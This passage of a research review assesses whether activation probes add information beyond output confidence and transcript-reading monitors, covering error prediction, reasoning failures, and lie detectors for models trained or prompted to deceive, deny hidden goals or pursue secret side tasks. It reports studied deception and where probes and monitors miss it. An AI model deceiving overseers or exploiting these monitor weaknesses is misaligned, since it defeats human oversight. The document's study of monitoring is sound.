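Size does not explain the pattern. Qwen models score between 0.21 and 0.28 at sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, while Llama's score drops sharply between 1 and 3 billion. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have very different scores, even though they have the same number of layers, vector size and number of attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry information between token positions). Architecture in this broad sense therefore can't be the whole explanation. The companies that trained these models also used different data and methods.

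The labels "healthy" and "collapsed" also depend on the controls. When entropy is added as a control, the healthy Qwen2.5-7B falls to 0.103, about what the collapsed Llama models scored without that control. Qwen2.5-7B still scores above Pythia-410M under the same controls, but adding entropy halves the gap between them.

### Pythia: the same training text in different shapes

Pythia is a set of models built for comparisons of this kind. All sizes share the same training text, tokenizer and type of optimizer, but learning rate and batch size vary with size. One version of Pythia-1.4B was trained on the same text with duplicates removed.

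| Model | Layers | Heads | Partial correlation | Output-controlled residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 8 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| Pythia-1.4B, deduplicated | 24 | 16 | 0.100 | −0.012 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
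| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

The three models with the lowest scores all have 24 layers and 16 heads, and Carmichael concludes that this configuration causes the collapse. No other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the data can't separate the effect of depth from that of head count.

The two lowest scores may not show an effect of shape at all. Carmichael reports p = 0.036 without the deduplicated version, because only one of the 28 possible pairs of the eight models produces a gap that large. That calculation treats the 24-layer, 16-head pair as chosen in advance. Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B also share a shape, so if shape were irrelevant, the two lowest scores would fall on a matching pair in 2 of 28 cases, or 7%. Including the deduplicated version lowers Carmichael's p-value to 0.012, but that version is a near-copy of a model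 already in the test.

Each score also comes from a single training run of the language model. Carmichael repeated the measurements with seven random seeds, but these changed only the probe's starting weights. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released PolyPythias, which adds nine training runs for each of five Pythia sizes, including 410M. Carmichael did not test these models, but if the configuration causes the collapse, all nine extra 410M models should collapse too.

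### Did training erase the signal?

Carmichael also measured Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B at ten points during training. These are partial correlations at seven of them.

| Training step | Pythia-1B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 0.314 |
| 16,000 | 0.134 | 0.123 |
| 32,000 | 0.252 | 0.113 |
| 64,000 | 0.257 | 0.214 |
| 128,000 | 0.206 | 0.125 |
| 143,000 (final) | 0.246 | 0.106 |

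Both models start with a strong signal, so the 24-layer Pythia-1.4B can represent it. Carmichael thinks training then erased the signal in Pythia-1.4B and preserved it in Pythia-1B. The larger model ended up better at predicting text, so a low score does not indicate a worse language model.

"Erased" overstates these results. Pythia-1.4B was back above the healthy threshold at step 64,000, and Pythia-1B was below the collapse threshold at step 16,000. If training had stopped at either point, at least one of the two models would have received the opposite label. Scores changed by about 0.1 between neighbouring measurements, and the final gap between the models is 0.14.

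### A missing signal or a failed probe?

A low score could mean that the activations lack the signal or that the probe failed to learn it. Carmichael tried other layers and more flexible probes on collapsed models, and neither raised the score to the healthy range. But two of the study's results show that this type of probe can miss a signal that is present.

On Qwen2.5-7B, a probe trained on Wikipedia and tested on C4, a large collection of web pages, had a partial correlation of 0.191. A probe trained on C4 scored −0.029 on the same kind of text. The activations clearly held a usable signal that the probe trained on C4 missed. The same happened on most of the other models tested. Carmichael attributes this to noisier labels on web text, which is plausible, but then Llama's labels on Wikipedia might also be too noisy.

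The other concerns the amount of training data. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the score stayed near 0.15 with up to 450 training tokens for each number in the activation vector, then rose to 0.215 at 600 and 0.248 at 1,000. Carmichael used 600 for this model and 350 as the standard elsewhere. For Pythia-410M, 350 means about 358,000 tokens in total, fewer than the roughly 400,000 to 540,000 at which Qwen's signal emerged. GPT-2 and the smallest Pythia models show strong signals with even less data, so the threshold must vary between models. Carmichael argues that collapsed models had enough data, but the totals given are for the two Llama models, which had more than a million tokens. Rerunning Pythia-410M with three times the data would test this and take little compute.

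Other probes do find information about errors in the collapsed models. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave Pythia models six pairs of words followed by distracting text, then asked for the partner of one of the words. Early in training, a probe on Pythia-1.4B picked the right word in 75 of the 330 cases that the model got wrong. By the end of training, it did so in 225 of 272. On this task, the information became easier to read while Carmichael's signal faded over the same period of training.

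However, this result doesn't show that the probe outperforms the output. When Ravulapalli and Chadha tested with new wording, a classifier on the final layer's activations was right on 14% of the fully trained model's errors, and a classifier on the logits of the candidate words was right on 18%. The difference in their log loss was indistinguishable from zero.

Goel and colleagues detected planted arithmetic mistakes almost perfectly, though not the wrong answers that followed, on models that included the instruction-tuned versions of the two collapsed Llama models. The probe built by Li and colleagues added more on multiple-choice questions for Llama 3.1 8B than for Qwen2.5-7B, the reverse of Carmichael's order. A model's score on one criterion is therefore a poor guide to what a probe would add on another.

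No independent replication of Carmichael's study seems to have appeared by December 2026, although the code and results are public. The study also doesn't show what happens in models above 32 billion parameters.

### One error in eight

The study's main practical claim is that a probe catches about one in eight errors that confidence misses when each monitor flags 20% of cases. The figure is an exclusive catch, so it is a share of all errors and needs comparing with the exclusive catch of random flags. If a random flagger marks a share f of cases, and confidence misses a share m of the errors, then

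Exclusive catch of random flags = f × m

In the Wikipedia experiments, Carmichael counts a token as an error if its loss is above the median, so half of all tokens are errors. On GPT-2, confidence misses about 81% of errors when it flags 10% of tokens, and 65% when it flags 20%. Flagging tokens at random at the same rates would therefore give exclusive catches of 8.1% and 13.0%.

For the other models, we can calculate the minimum share of errors that random flags would catch and confidence would miss. Flagging 20% of tokens can catch at most 40% of the errors, even if every flag is correct. Confidence must then miss at least 60% of the errors, and random flags would catch a fifth of those, or at least 12% of all errors. At a 10% flag rate, the minimum is 8%.

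| Monitor | 10% flagged | 20% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, Mistral 7B | 11.4% | 14.5% |
| Probe, GPT-2 | 10.8% | 14.9% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-7B | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Probe, Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% | 12.0% |
| Probe, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.4% | 11.6% |
| Random flags, GPT-2 | 8.1% | 13.0% |
| Random flags, minimum for any model | 8.0% | 12.0% |

The probe's real margin on GPT-2 is 2.7 percentage points at the lower flag rate and 1.9 at the higher one. On Qwen2.5-7B, it is at most one point at a 20% flag rate. Qwen's partial correlation is almost three times that of Llama 3.1 8B, yet their exclusive catches differ by only 0.1 points at a 10% flag rate. The choice between these two models would hardly matter to an overseer who flags a fixed share of tokens.

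Exclusive catch is an incomplete measure because it ignores false alarms. A probe that overlaps heavily with confidence can score below random flags and still be more accurate on the few extra tokens it flags. To judge that, an overseer would also need the number of correct predictions the probe flagged, which Carmichael does not report.

The one-in-eight claim comes from question answering. Carmichael applied the Wikipedia-trained probes of three instruction-tuned models, without further training, to reading comprehension, medical exam questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In seven of the nine pairings of model and question set, the exclusive catch at a 20% flag rate was between 10.9% and 13.4%. In the other two it was 6.6% and 4.1%.

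Carmichael computed no random baseline for these tasks, but the formula gives a range. Qwen2.5-7B got about 40% of 1,000 medical questions wrong. If confidence identified errors perfectly, flagging the 20% of answers with the lowest confidence would catch half the errors, and flagging a random 20% would catch a further 10% of all errors. If confidence were no better than chance, the random flags would add 16%. The probe added 13.4%, which is near the middle of that range and beats random flags only if confidence catches more than a third of the errors. With about 400 errors in the sample, the 13.4% also has a margin of error of more than three points.

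On TruthfulQA, Carmichael looked separately at fluent falsehoods, the wrong answers that a model gave with high confidence. The probes were close to chance on these errors, with AUROCs of 0.499 on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.556 on Phi-3 Mini and 0.568 on Mistral 7B. All three models are from families with a healthy signal on Wikipedia.

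## Do signals formed after the answer or during reasoning add more?

Most of the probes described so far read activations before or at the answer. Second-order theories of confidence suggest that activations formed after the answer could reveal errors that the answer's probabilities do not. Models that reason at length write thousands of tokens before they answer, and a monitor could also check for signs of error during that reasoning.

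### Reading the line break after an answer

Kumaran and colleagues tested the idea of a later signal on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, with 7,227 trivia questions. Gemma first gave a short answer and picked one of ten phrases for its confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A new prompt then showed it the question and its answer, followed by a line break and an instruction to reply Y or N on whether the answer was correct. Finally, the researchers asked it again for the correct answer. Gemma always wrote its most probable token, so random sampling could not have changed its answer.

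The probes read activations from layer 30 of 62 at the line break. Each position in the model can use only the text up to that point, so these activations depend on the question and the answer but not on the later instruction to check the answer.

Gemma got 75.5% of the questions right on the first attempt and 79.2% on the second. It approved 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. The table shows how well the researchers could predict Gemma's behavior. The baselines combine the answer's log-probability and verbal confidence with other signals that depend on the outcome.

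| Outcome | Answers | Baseline | Probe alone | Fused model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y or N, all answers | 7,223 | 0.908 | 0.986 | 0.983 |
| Y or N, wrong answers only | 1,764 | 0.715 | 0.958 | 0.948 |
| Whether Gemma changes a wrong answer | 1,764 | 0.901 | 0.921 | 0.931 |
| Whether the second answer is right after a wrong first one | 1,764 | 0.724 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| The same, only where Gemma changed its answer | 856 | 0.475 | 0.614 | 0.605 |

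The probe improves predictions of Gemma's own judgement much more than predictions of the truth. Among wrong answers, it closes 82% of the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC when predicting the Y or N reply, but only 13% when predicting whether the second answer is right.

Predicting Gemma's reply is also of limited use, because an overseer can ask Gemma for it. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the difference between the log-probabilities of Y and N, which are part of the model's output. Even a perfect prediction of Gemma's replies would miss the 68% of errors that Gemma approved.

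Kumaran and colleagues do not report a fused model for predicting whether the original answer is wrong, which is the outcome an overseer would care about first. Output confidence predicted this with an AUROC of 0.76, and verbal confidence with 0.74. The Y and N probabilities may be a stronger baseline than either. The researchers estimate from Gemma's replies that right and wrong answers are 1.67 standard deviations apart, which would give an AUROC of about 0.88 if the underlying scores are normally distributed with equal variance. The 0.88 figure is rough because it extrapolates from a single threshold.

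### Which errors can the model fix?

The researchers also used nested regressions. The baseline included log-probability, verbal confidence, the Y or N reply and question difficulty, measured as the share of 20 sampled answers that were right. Adding the probe raised AUROC from 0.919 to 0.958 for predicting whether Gemma changed its answer, and from 0.915 to 0.934 for predicting whether its second answer was right.

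The paper does not state which answers these regressions cover. The baseline of 0.915 is far above the 0.724 for wrong first answers, so the regressions probably include right first answers too. Gemma almost always kept those, so it is easy to predict that the second answer will be right. We can therefore learn little about errors from the gain of 0.019.

The 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed are a harder test. About a third of the new answers were right, and the behavioural signals could not predict which. Verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.524, the difference between Y and N had 0.531, and the combined baseline fell below chance. The probe reached 0.614, a modest gain. Its p-value was below 0.01, but it comes from an ordinary test on out-of-fold scores, which can give too many false positives. A classifier using only word counts and text length reached 0.585 for second answers, though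 the paper doesn't say whether that was on the same 856 cases.

Replications support the direction of the result. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe scored 0.679 on changed wrong answers and the baseline scored 0.575. On a task where Gemma had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the probe scored 0.862 and the baseline 0.512. But the probes did not transfer between tasks. The probe trained on trivia scored 0.547 on the sentence task, and the probe trained on the sentence task scored 0.477 on trivia, so an overseer would need graded corrections from each task.

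The researchers also had GPT-4o write wrong answers for Gemma to check. The probe predicted successful corrections with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86. The paper describes the behavioural signals as at or near chance, but its results list baselines of 0.64 to 0.71. The comparison also favours the probe because the baseline did not include the log-probability of the original answer. Gemma had originally answered most of these questions correctly, so a probe could do well just by detecting which questions Gemma could answer correctly.

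Kumaran and colleagues argue that the probe detects more than difficulty because its weights are almost at right angles to those of a probe trained to predict the share of correct samples. But two probes with weights at right angles can give identical scores, for example if each reads a different one of two numbers in the activations that always rise and fall together. The regression that controls for difficulty is better evidence, although estimating difficulty from 20 samples is imprecise and can leave some of the effect of difficulty in the probe's contribution.

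Gemma later changed 27% of its confident errors, the wrong answers it had approved with a Y. The probe predicted which ones it would change with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.556 for the baseline. Gemma's activations therefore contained signs of doubt that its reply did not show. However, the probe was again scored on predicting what the model did next, and many of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another.

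### What interventions add to a prediction

A predictive gain shows that activations contain useful information, but not that the model uses it. To test for use, Kumaran and colleagues altered activations while Gemma checked 1,000 of its answers. Replacing the vectors of the answer's tokens with averages nearly eliminated Gemma's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, reducing the separation between them from 1.17 standard deviations to 0.09. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in layer 30 alone, raised the separation to 0.89, recovering 74% of the loss.

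They also tried the reverse, leaving the answer intact and replacing the activations at the line break. This had almost no effect, apparently because the answer's last token carried the same information. The separation was 0.82 when they replaced the activations at that token in layer 27, and 0.31 when they replaced those at both positions. The information at the line break is therefore sufficient for Gemma's reply but not necessary. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern.

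These experiments make it less likely that the probe relies on an accidental by-product of the dataset, but they don't increase its predictive gain. Restoring the activations at later positions changed nothing, but probes there could also predict the reply, so an overseer who only wants a prediction could read those positions instead. The experiments swapped the whole vector at the line break, so they don't show that Gemma uses the particular direction the probe reads. Because they measured the effect on Gemma's checking, they don't show that the line break improves its second answers either.

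### Long reasoning

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which reason in writing before they answer. Each model made 144,000 attempts at 35,854 hard math problems. About 20% of Qwen3-4B's attempts and 17% of Qwen3-8B's ended in a wrong answer.

Their main probe is a small transformer with 15 to 17 million weights, much larger than a linear probe. At each step of the reasoning, it takes activations from two layers and predicts whether the final answer will be right. The baseline is a classifier trained on eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, how many sentences it writes and where the final answer appears. The last column is calculated from the researchers' figures.

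| Model | Text features | Probe alone | Gain from adding the probe (95% interval) | Share of remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.037 (0.034 to 0.040) | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.773 | 0.809 | 0.041 (0.037 to 0.045) | 18% |

The researchers had decided in advance that the probe had to beat the text features by at least 0.05, but it beat them by only about 0.036. The gain is still well established, because the test covered almost 120,000 attempts per model on problems not used in training. It also closes about the same share of the remaining gap as most of the gains on short answers.

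However, the baseline is much weaker than the one Li and colleagues used for short answers. It has no token probabilities or repeated samples, and its eleven features capture far less than a language model could by reading the reasoning. The gain over a full output-side baseline would probably be smaller. But because of an alignment error, the activations recorded for the final step came from an earlier step in about half of the attempts, so a corrected probe might do better.

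Subhnil and colleagues also examined which errors the probe misses. They restarted each failed attempt from many points in its reasoning and let the model finish it, usually 8 or 16 times per point. On some problems, the model almost never succeeded, even from the start. In other attempts, it could recover until a particular step, after which nearly every continuation failed. In the rest, it could still reach the right answer from the last point tested.

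On the 8B model, the probe missed 80% of the failures on problems the model could not solve, meaning it gave those attempts at least a 50% chance of being right. It missed 82% of the failures with a point of no return and 47% of those that were recoverable to the end. These miss rates are high partly because most attempts succeed, so a calibrated probe will seldom put the chance of success below 50%. But the probe was best at flagging attempts that another try might fix, and an overseer can try again without a probe. The researchers did not measure how the text features performed on each kind of failure, so the probe's gain could be distributed differently from its misses.

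Single probes were no better than a simple rule at finding the step where an attempt became unrecoverable. These steps usually come late, so the rule always picks a step a fixed fraction of the way through. On the 4B model, the probe came within two steps of the right one in 46.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for the rule. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. An average of five probes beat it by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training settings.

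### Two answers to the same question

The text features used by Subhnil's team describe the reasoning but do not directly measure how hard the problem is. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, shows how much this difficulty can matter. Kirin studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs each token through the same 48 layers four times. The questions were logic puzzles that give facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The probe read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin excluded answers that had stated a conclusion by then.

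On 599 questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758 and the token log-probabilities had 0.515. But prompt length and the number of proof steps, used without activations, reached 0.686. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder puzzles and added six facts about each question to the baseline. One of these facts was the correct option, so this baseline is a control rather than a competing method. The baseline scored 0.681, the probe 0.683 and the fused model 0.734. The gain over the baseline fell from 0.243 to 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. The different puzzles and a change in how Kirin combined the scores may explain part of the drop.

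Even that interval depends on the arbitrary division of questions into cross-validation folds. Kirin repeated the analysis with 31 different divisions, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of them.

Comparing answers to the same question removes the effect of question difficulty. Suppose a model gives ten answers to an easy question, nine of them right, and ten to a hard one, three of them right. A monitor that detects only question difficulty gives every answer to the hard question the same high risk score and every answer to the easy one the same low score. Across all 96 pairs of a wrong and a right answer, its AUROC is 0.81, because most of the wrong answers are to the hard question and most of the right ones are to the easy question. In the 30 pairs where both answers are to the same question, the two scores are always equal, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance.

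The within-question comparison is therefore stricter, because a probe can pass it only by detecting something that differs between two attempts at the same question. Topic, format and difficulty are the same for both attempts, so the researcher doesn't need to measure them. The table shows how often Kirin's probes gave the right answer the higher score.

| Model and task | Pairs | Right answer scored higher (95% interval) |
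|---|---|---|
| Ouro-RLTT, logic, held-out questions | 73 | 74% (64% to 83%) |
| Ouro-RLTT, logic, all questions with out-of-fold scores | 237 | 71% (65% to 77%) |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, logic | 102 | 57% (46% to 67%) |
| Ouro-RLTT, school mathematics | 253 | 53% (45% to 61%) |

Together, the log-probabilities and question features ordered only 52% of the 73 held-out pairs correctly. The probe's signal therefore contained information beyond difficulty and simple measures of output confidence. On the other model and the other task, the intervals include chance.

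The information was also in the text. A classifier that counted words and short strings in the prompt and the same 48 tokens ordered 75% of the held-out pairs correctly, and DeBERTa, a small language model that Kirin trained for the purpose, ordered 72%. This may be because wrong answers often reached a conclusion sooner than correct ones, as happened in 78% of the 237 pairs. The probe ordered 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the others, so it may mainly have detected attempts that were rushing to a conclusion, which a reader of the text could also notice.

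The early probe also did not improve decisions made after all four answers to a question were finished. For these decisions, Kirin built a baseline from the answers' agreement, length, log-probabilities and entropy, along with the question features. Adding the probe made no measurable difference to which answers a filter should withhold. The probe may still help catch errors that repeated sampling misses. Among 1,855 answers that matched every other usable answer to the same question, it separated wrong from right with an AUROC of 0.69 (0.60 to 0.77), though only 36 of those answers were wrong.

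Within-question comparisons can't test a probe on questions where the model gives the same wrong answer every time, because there is no right answer to compare it with. A probe that fails these comparisons may still help an overseer as a measure of question difficulty, if it beats measures that are easier to compute.

### Detecting a mistake without predicting its effect

A probe can also detect a mistake in the middle of a reasoning chain and still fail to predict the outcome. Goel and colleagues found this with mistakes they planted in arithmetic problems of two to four steps, such as adding two numbers that should have been multiplied. Their probes detected the mistakes almost perfectly, and this largely carried over to kinds of mistake missing from the training data, with an AUROC above 0.91.

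Much of this signal was probably available in the text. On Qwen2.5-3B, a probe reached about 0.91 using the average of the layer-zero vectors, before the model had done any processing. Those vectors depend only on which tokens the text contains, so a classifier that counted tokens might have done about as well. Because the mistakes were in simple arithmetic, checking the text with a calculator would have worked better than either method.

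The researchers tested whether the same probes could predict which mistakes damaged the final answer, meaning that the model got it wrong with the mistake and right without it. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.53. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe had detected the mistakes almost perfectly, but it predicted damage less well than a simple output signal, the average gap between the model's two most probable tokens (0.53 versus 0.621).

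These figures are too imprecise to rule out modest predictive value. The accuracies that Goel and colleagues report imply about 86 problems per condition, and the models solved at most 31% of them even without a planted mistake. If the damage test used the same problems, each model had at most 27 damaged cases, and each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.07.

The design also explains why the probe detected mistakes well but predicted their damage poorly. It learned to separate chains with a mistake from chains without one, but the damage test included only chains with a mistake. A monitor could correctly give all of these chains a high score, but those scores would not help rank them by damage. An intervention on Qwen2.5-3B also suggests that the planted mistakes were not the main cause of wrong answers. When the probe raised an alarm, the researchers had the model redo the previous step.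 This corrected 21 wrong final answers but made 16 right ones wrong. A probe trained directly on final outcomes might have predicted the damage better, but the researchers did not train one.

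## Do probes for deception, misuse and insecure code add to reading the text?

Output confidence is a weaker baseline for probes meant to detect lies or harm than for probes that predict wrong answers, because token probabilities measure how likely the model is to write each word. A model told to lie can assign very high probability to every word of the lie, and so can a model explaining how to carry out an attack. An overseer would normally look for such behaviour by reading the transcript or having another language model read it, so a transcript reader is the fair baseline. Token probabilities should be included as a further check, because they take almost no extra computation and some lies may be less fluent than the truth.

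How much a probe could add depends on whether the transcript already shows that the model said something false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) calls a falsehood contextual if something earlier in the transcript contradicts it, as when an agent deletes a file and then denies it. It calls a falsehood introspective if an observer would need to know more about the model to recognize it, as when a model falsely denies having a hidden goal.

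When the transcript settles a fact, no monitor can beat a perfect reader of the transcript, by the same data-processing argument as before. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested how close real monitors come to a perfect score. Each monitor had to pick the true summary of a conversation from a set where the other versions had one or two false details. A language model that read the transcript closed 92% to 100% of the gap between chance and a perfect score, while monitors that used a single activation closed at most about 30%. But many overseers can't afford to run a near-perfect reader on every conversation, and a probe may still help a weaker reader.

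### Strategic deception

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using two datasets. One paired simple factual statements with instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the other contained responses to simple role-play scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic behaviour, such as hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probe flagged 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

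The reported catch rate may be too high. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) replicated the work and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses. Correcting this lowered the catch rate on the role-play test from 96% to 73.2%. The ordinary chats also had nothing to do with deception, so they are a weak test of false alarms on honest conversations that mention it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that such probes often flag fiction and role play, as a probe that partly detects the topic of deception would.

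Goldowsky-Dill's team also compared their probe with a monitor that reads the text, but they did not test the two together. According to Denamganaï, the team noted that the deception in their tests was visible in the text. A follow-up by Avi Parrack and colleagues used the right design, comparing a text monitor alone with one that also had the probe's output. They called the difference the black-to-white boost.

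Cooney and colleagues ran a larger comparison of detectors on 31 models, using trivia questions that the models answered under instructions to lie or to be honest. One detector uses output probabilities in a way that has little to do with confidence. It asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after its reply and trains a classifier on the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". On Llama-3.3-70B, this classifier and Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe tied, with a balanced accuracy of 0.84. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so chance is 0.5.) A judge model that read the transcript scored only 0.53 on Llama-3.3-70B and also did badly on the older Gemma models, but it scored above 0.9 on most others. A lie about a trivia question looks the same as a mistake unless the model writes out its reasoning, which Llama-3.3-70B and the older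 Gemmas do not do. This probably explains the judge's low scores on those models.

The researchers also trained 13 models to have a hidden belief or behaviour and deny it. Researchers use the term "model organisms" for models with deliberately trained flaws.

| Detector | What it uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe | Activations | 0.85 | 0.52 |
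| Probe trained on answers to "did you lie?" | Activations | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on 50 unrelated questions | Output probabilities | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Judge model | Text, including reasoning | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |

Neither kind of probe came close to the judge on the trained lies, though the judge had an advantage there because the researchers kept only cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the hidden belief. In a variant of the third detector, the researchers replaced the log-probabilities with activations from the same 50 questions, and the median score across models fell from 0.81 to 0.76. The activations should contain most of the information in the log-probabilities, so the score probably fell because the larger classifier was harder to train.

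### A combined lie detector

A competition in July 2026 came closer to a combination test. Nineteen teams built lie detectors for three families of models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. In one track, detectors could use the conversation, the suspect model's answers to questions, and a 9-billion-parameter judge model. In the other, they could also use activations and the suspect model's output probabilities. The research group EleutherAI, which led both tracks for most of the month, later published a retrospective.

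Its text method had the judge answer the user's question itself, list the factual claims in the suspect's reply, and then rate the reply as honest or deceptive. For the other track, the team added two signals to this method. One was the suspect's probabilities of "yes" and "no" when asked whether its own reply was accurate and honest. The other was a linear probe, which the team used only if the transcript included tool use and the judge found no claims to check. The table gives AUROCs on the two validation sets, Iris and Notus.

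| Test set and suspect | Text method | With added signals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, Nemotron | 0.976 | 0.987 | 0.011 |
| Iris, Qwen | 0.967 | 0.992 | 0.025 |
| Iris, Gemma | 0.956 | 0.983 | 0.027 |
| Notus, Nemotron | 0.923 | 0.905 | −0.018 |
| Notus, Qwen | 0.872 | 0.932 | 0.060 |
| Notus, Gemma | 0.859 | 0.871 | 0.012 |
| Average | 0.926 | 0.945 | 0.019 |

The average gain closes about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. But most of the gain may come from output probabilities, since the team applied the self-assessment to every transcript and the probe only to some. The team did not report how much the probe contributed on its own. Each set had about 400 transcripts, so individual differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could be chance. The team had also used the same leaderboard to refine its methods.

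EleutherAI restricted the probe because its probes had been unreliable. After the competition, it tested five of them on a broad set of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets but ranked honest replies as significantly more deceptive than lies on at least one other. A fused model that gave such a probe a fixed weight would do worse on that kind of lie than the text method alone.

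### Agents with a hidden task

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to solve this problem with more varied training data. They assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, nearly all containing contextual falsehoods or honest counterparts, and trained probes that combine activations from six layers. They then tested the probes on agents that carried out a user's task while secretly pursuing a second task. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and scored the activations at the answer.

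The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena tasks and 0.980 on the BashArena tasks, while the best text monitors reached 0.977 and 0.976. The difference was larger when only 1% of harmless steps were flagged. At that threshold, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the agent began its hidden task than a monitor based on the model Kimi K3 did.

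This study also compared probes with text monitors head to head, but a probe that ranks steps better than a monitor must add some information to that monitor's. It is less clear how much a probe would add for an overseer. The researchers withheld the agent's reasoning from the text monitors because they expect such reasoning to become less informative in future models. They also trained the probes on about 153,000 labelled transcripts but gave the monitors only instructions. On one of the three largest models, the text monitor had the higher AUROC.

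### Lies that the transcript cannot reveal

Probes are most likely to add information when the text is uninformative by design. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They asked each version about goals it had and goals it did not have. The same denial can be true from one version and false from another, so a reader who doesn't know how each was trained can't tell which is lying. The probe separated false denials from true ones with a median AUROC of 0.908.

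A simple output signal did as well as the probe. The researchers inserted the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the model's log-probabilities for "No" and "Yes". This gave a median AUROC of 0.913. The model's probabilities on a follow-up question are therefore a strong clue, even though its confidence in the words of its denial might be a poor one. The probe could still add information if it catches different lies, which could be tested by combining the two signals in one model. In a separate test, hints pushed models to change answers they had given consistently. Here the probe beat the follow-up probabilities on three smaller or less capable models, but both were nearly perfect on Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more.

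Models that read only the text can also detect false denials that the transcript itself doesn't reveal. EleutherAI collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired all 120 with the same reply, which said that Gemma did not know the answer. Three judge models still separated false denials from true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. They seem to have used their own knowledge to estimate Gemma's, since checking only whether a small judge could answer the question gave an AUROC of about 0.82. A probe for concealed knowledge therefore has to beat an estimate of how hard the question is, as a probe for wrong answers does.

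Denamganaï tested for a different hidden fact, whether a hint had caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The hint changed the answer in some prompts and pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway in others. The two kinds of prompt look alike, and only running the model without the hint shows which kind a prompt is. On two sets of questions, linear probes reached AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma 3 12B.

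A rule that attributes the answer to the hint whenever the hint points to a wrong option scored 0.82 on one of those sets without any information about the model. That rule can't help on questions where every hint was wrong, but Qwen's probe still scored 0.84 on them (interval 0.67 to 0.96). A language model reading Qwen's transcripts closed only about a fifth of the gap to a perfect score on such questions, so the activations seem to add information beyond the text here. But the probe reads the activations just before the model writes its answer letter, when the letter probabilities are also available. Those probabilities should be included in the baseline, because a model is probably more confident in an answer when the hint agrees with it.

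### Does the probe detect the situation or the behaviour?

A probe can also succeed by recognising the kind of scenario the model is in. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether probes could give a warning before a model acts. In one experiment, they gave Llama-3.1-8B the opening of an unsafe reply and trained probes on the activations at the last token of that opening. Probes identified the subject area of the prompt almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting what the model would do next reached an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. When probes trained on one subject area were tested on another, they did no better than that guess in five of six cases.

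They also found a direction in activation space that perfectly separated a fine-tuned Qwen coding model from the original. It would have been useless as an alarm, because its score did not cross the threshold in any of 342 cases where the model then continued an unsafe reply. The study has no text-reading baseline, but a text reader would also easily identify the subject area, so most of what the Llama probes detected is unlikely to be new to an overseer.

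Natarajan and colleagues argue that deception is too varied for one probe. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with Goldowsky-Dill's method and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the differences in performance, and the choice of layer for 2.7%. Across ten test sets, the original wording averaged an AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Picking the best wording for each test set raised the average to 0.797.

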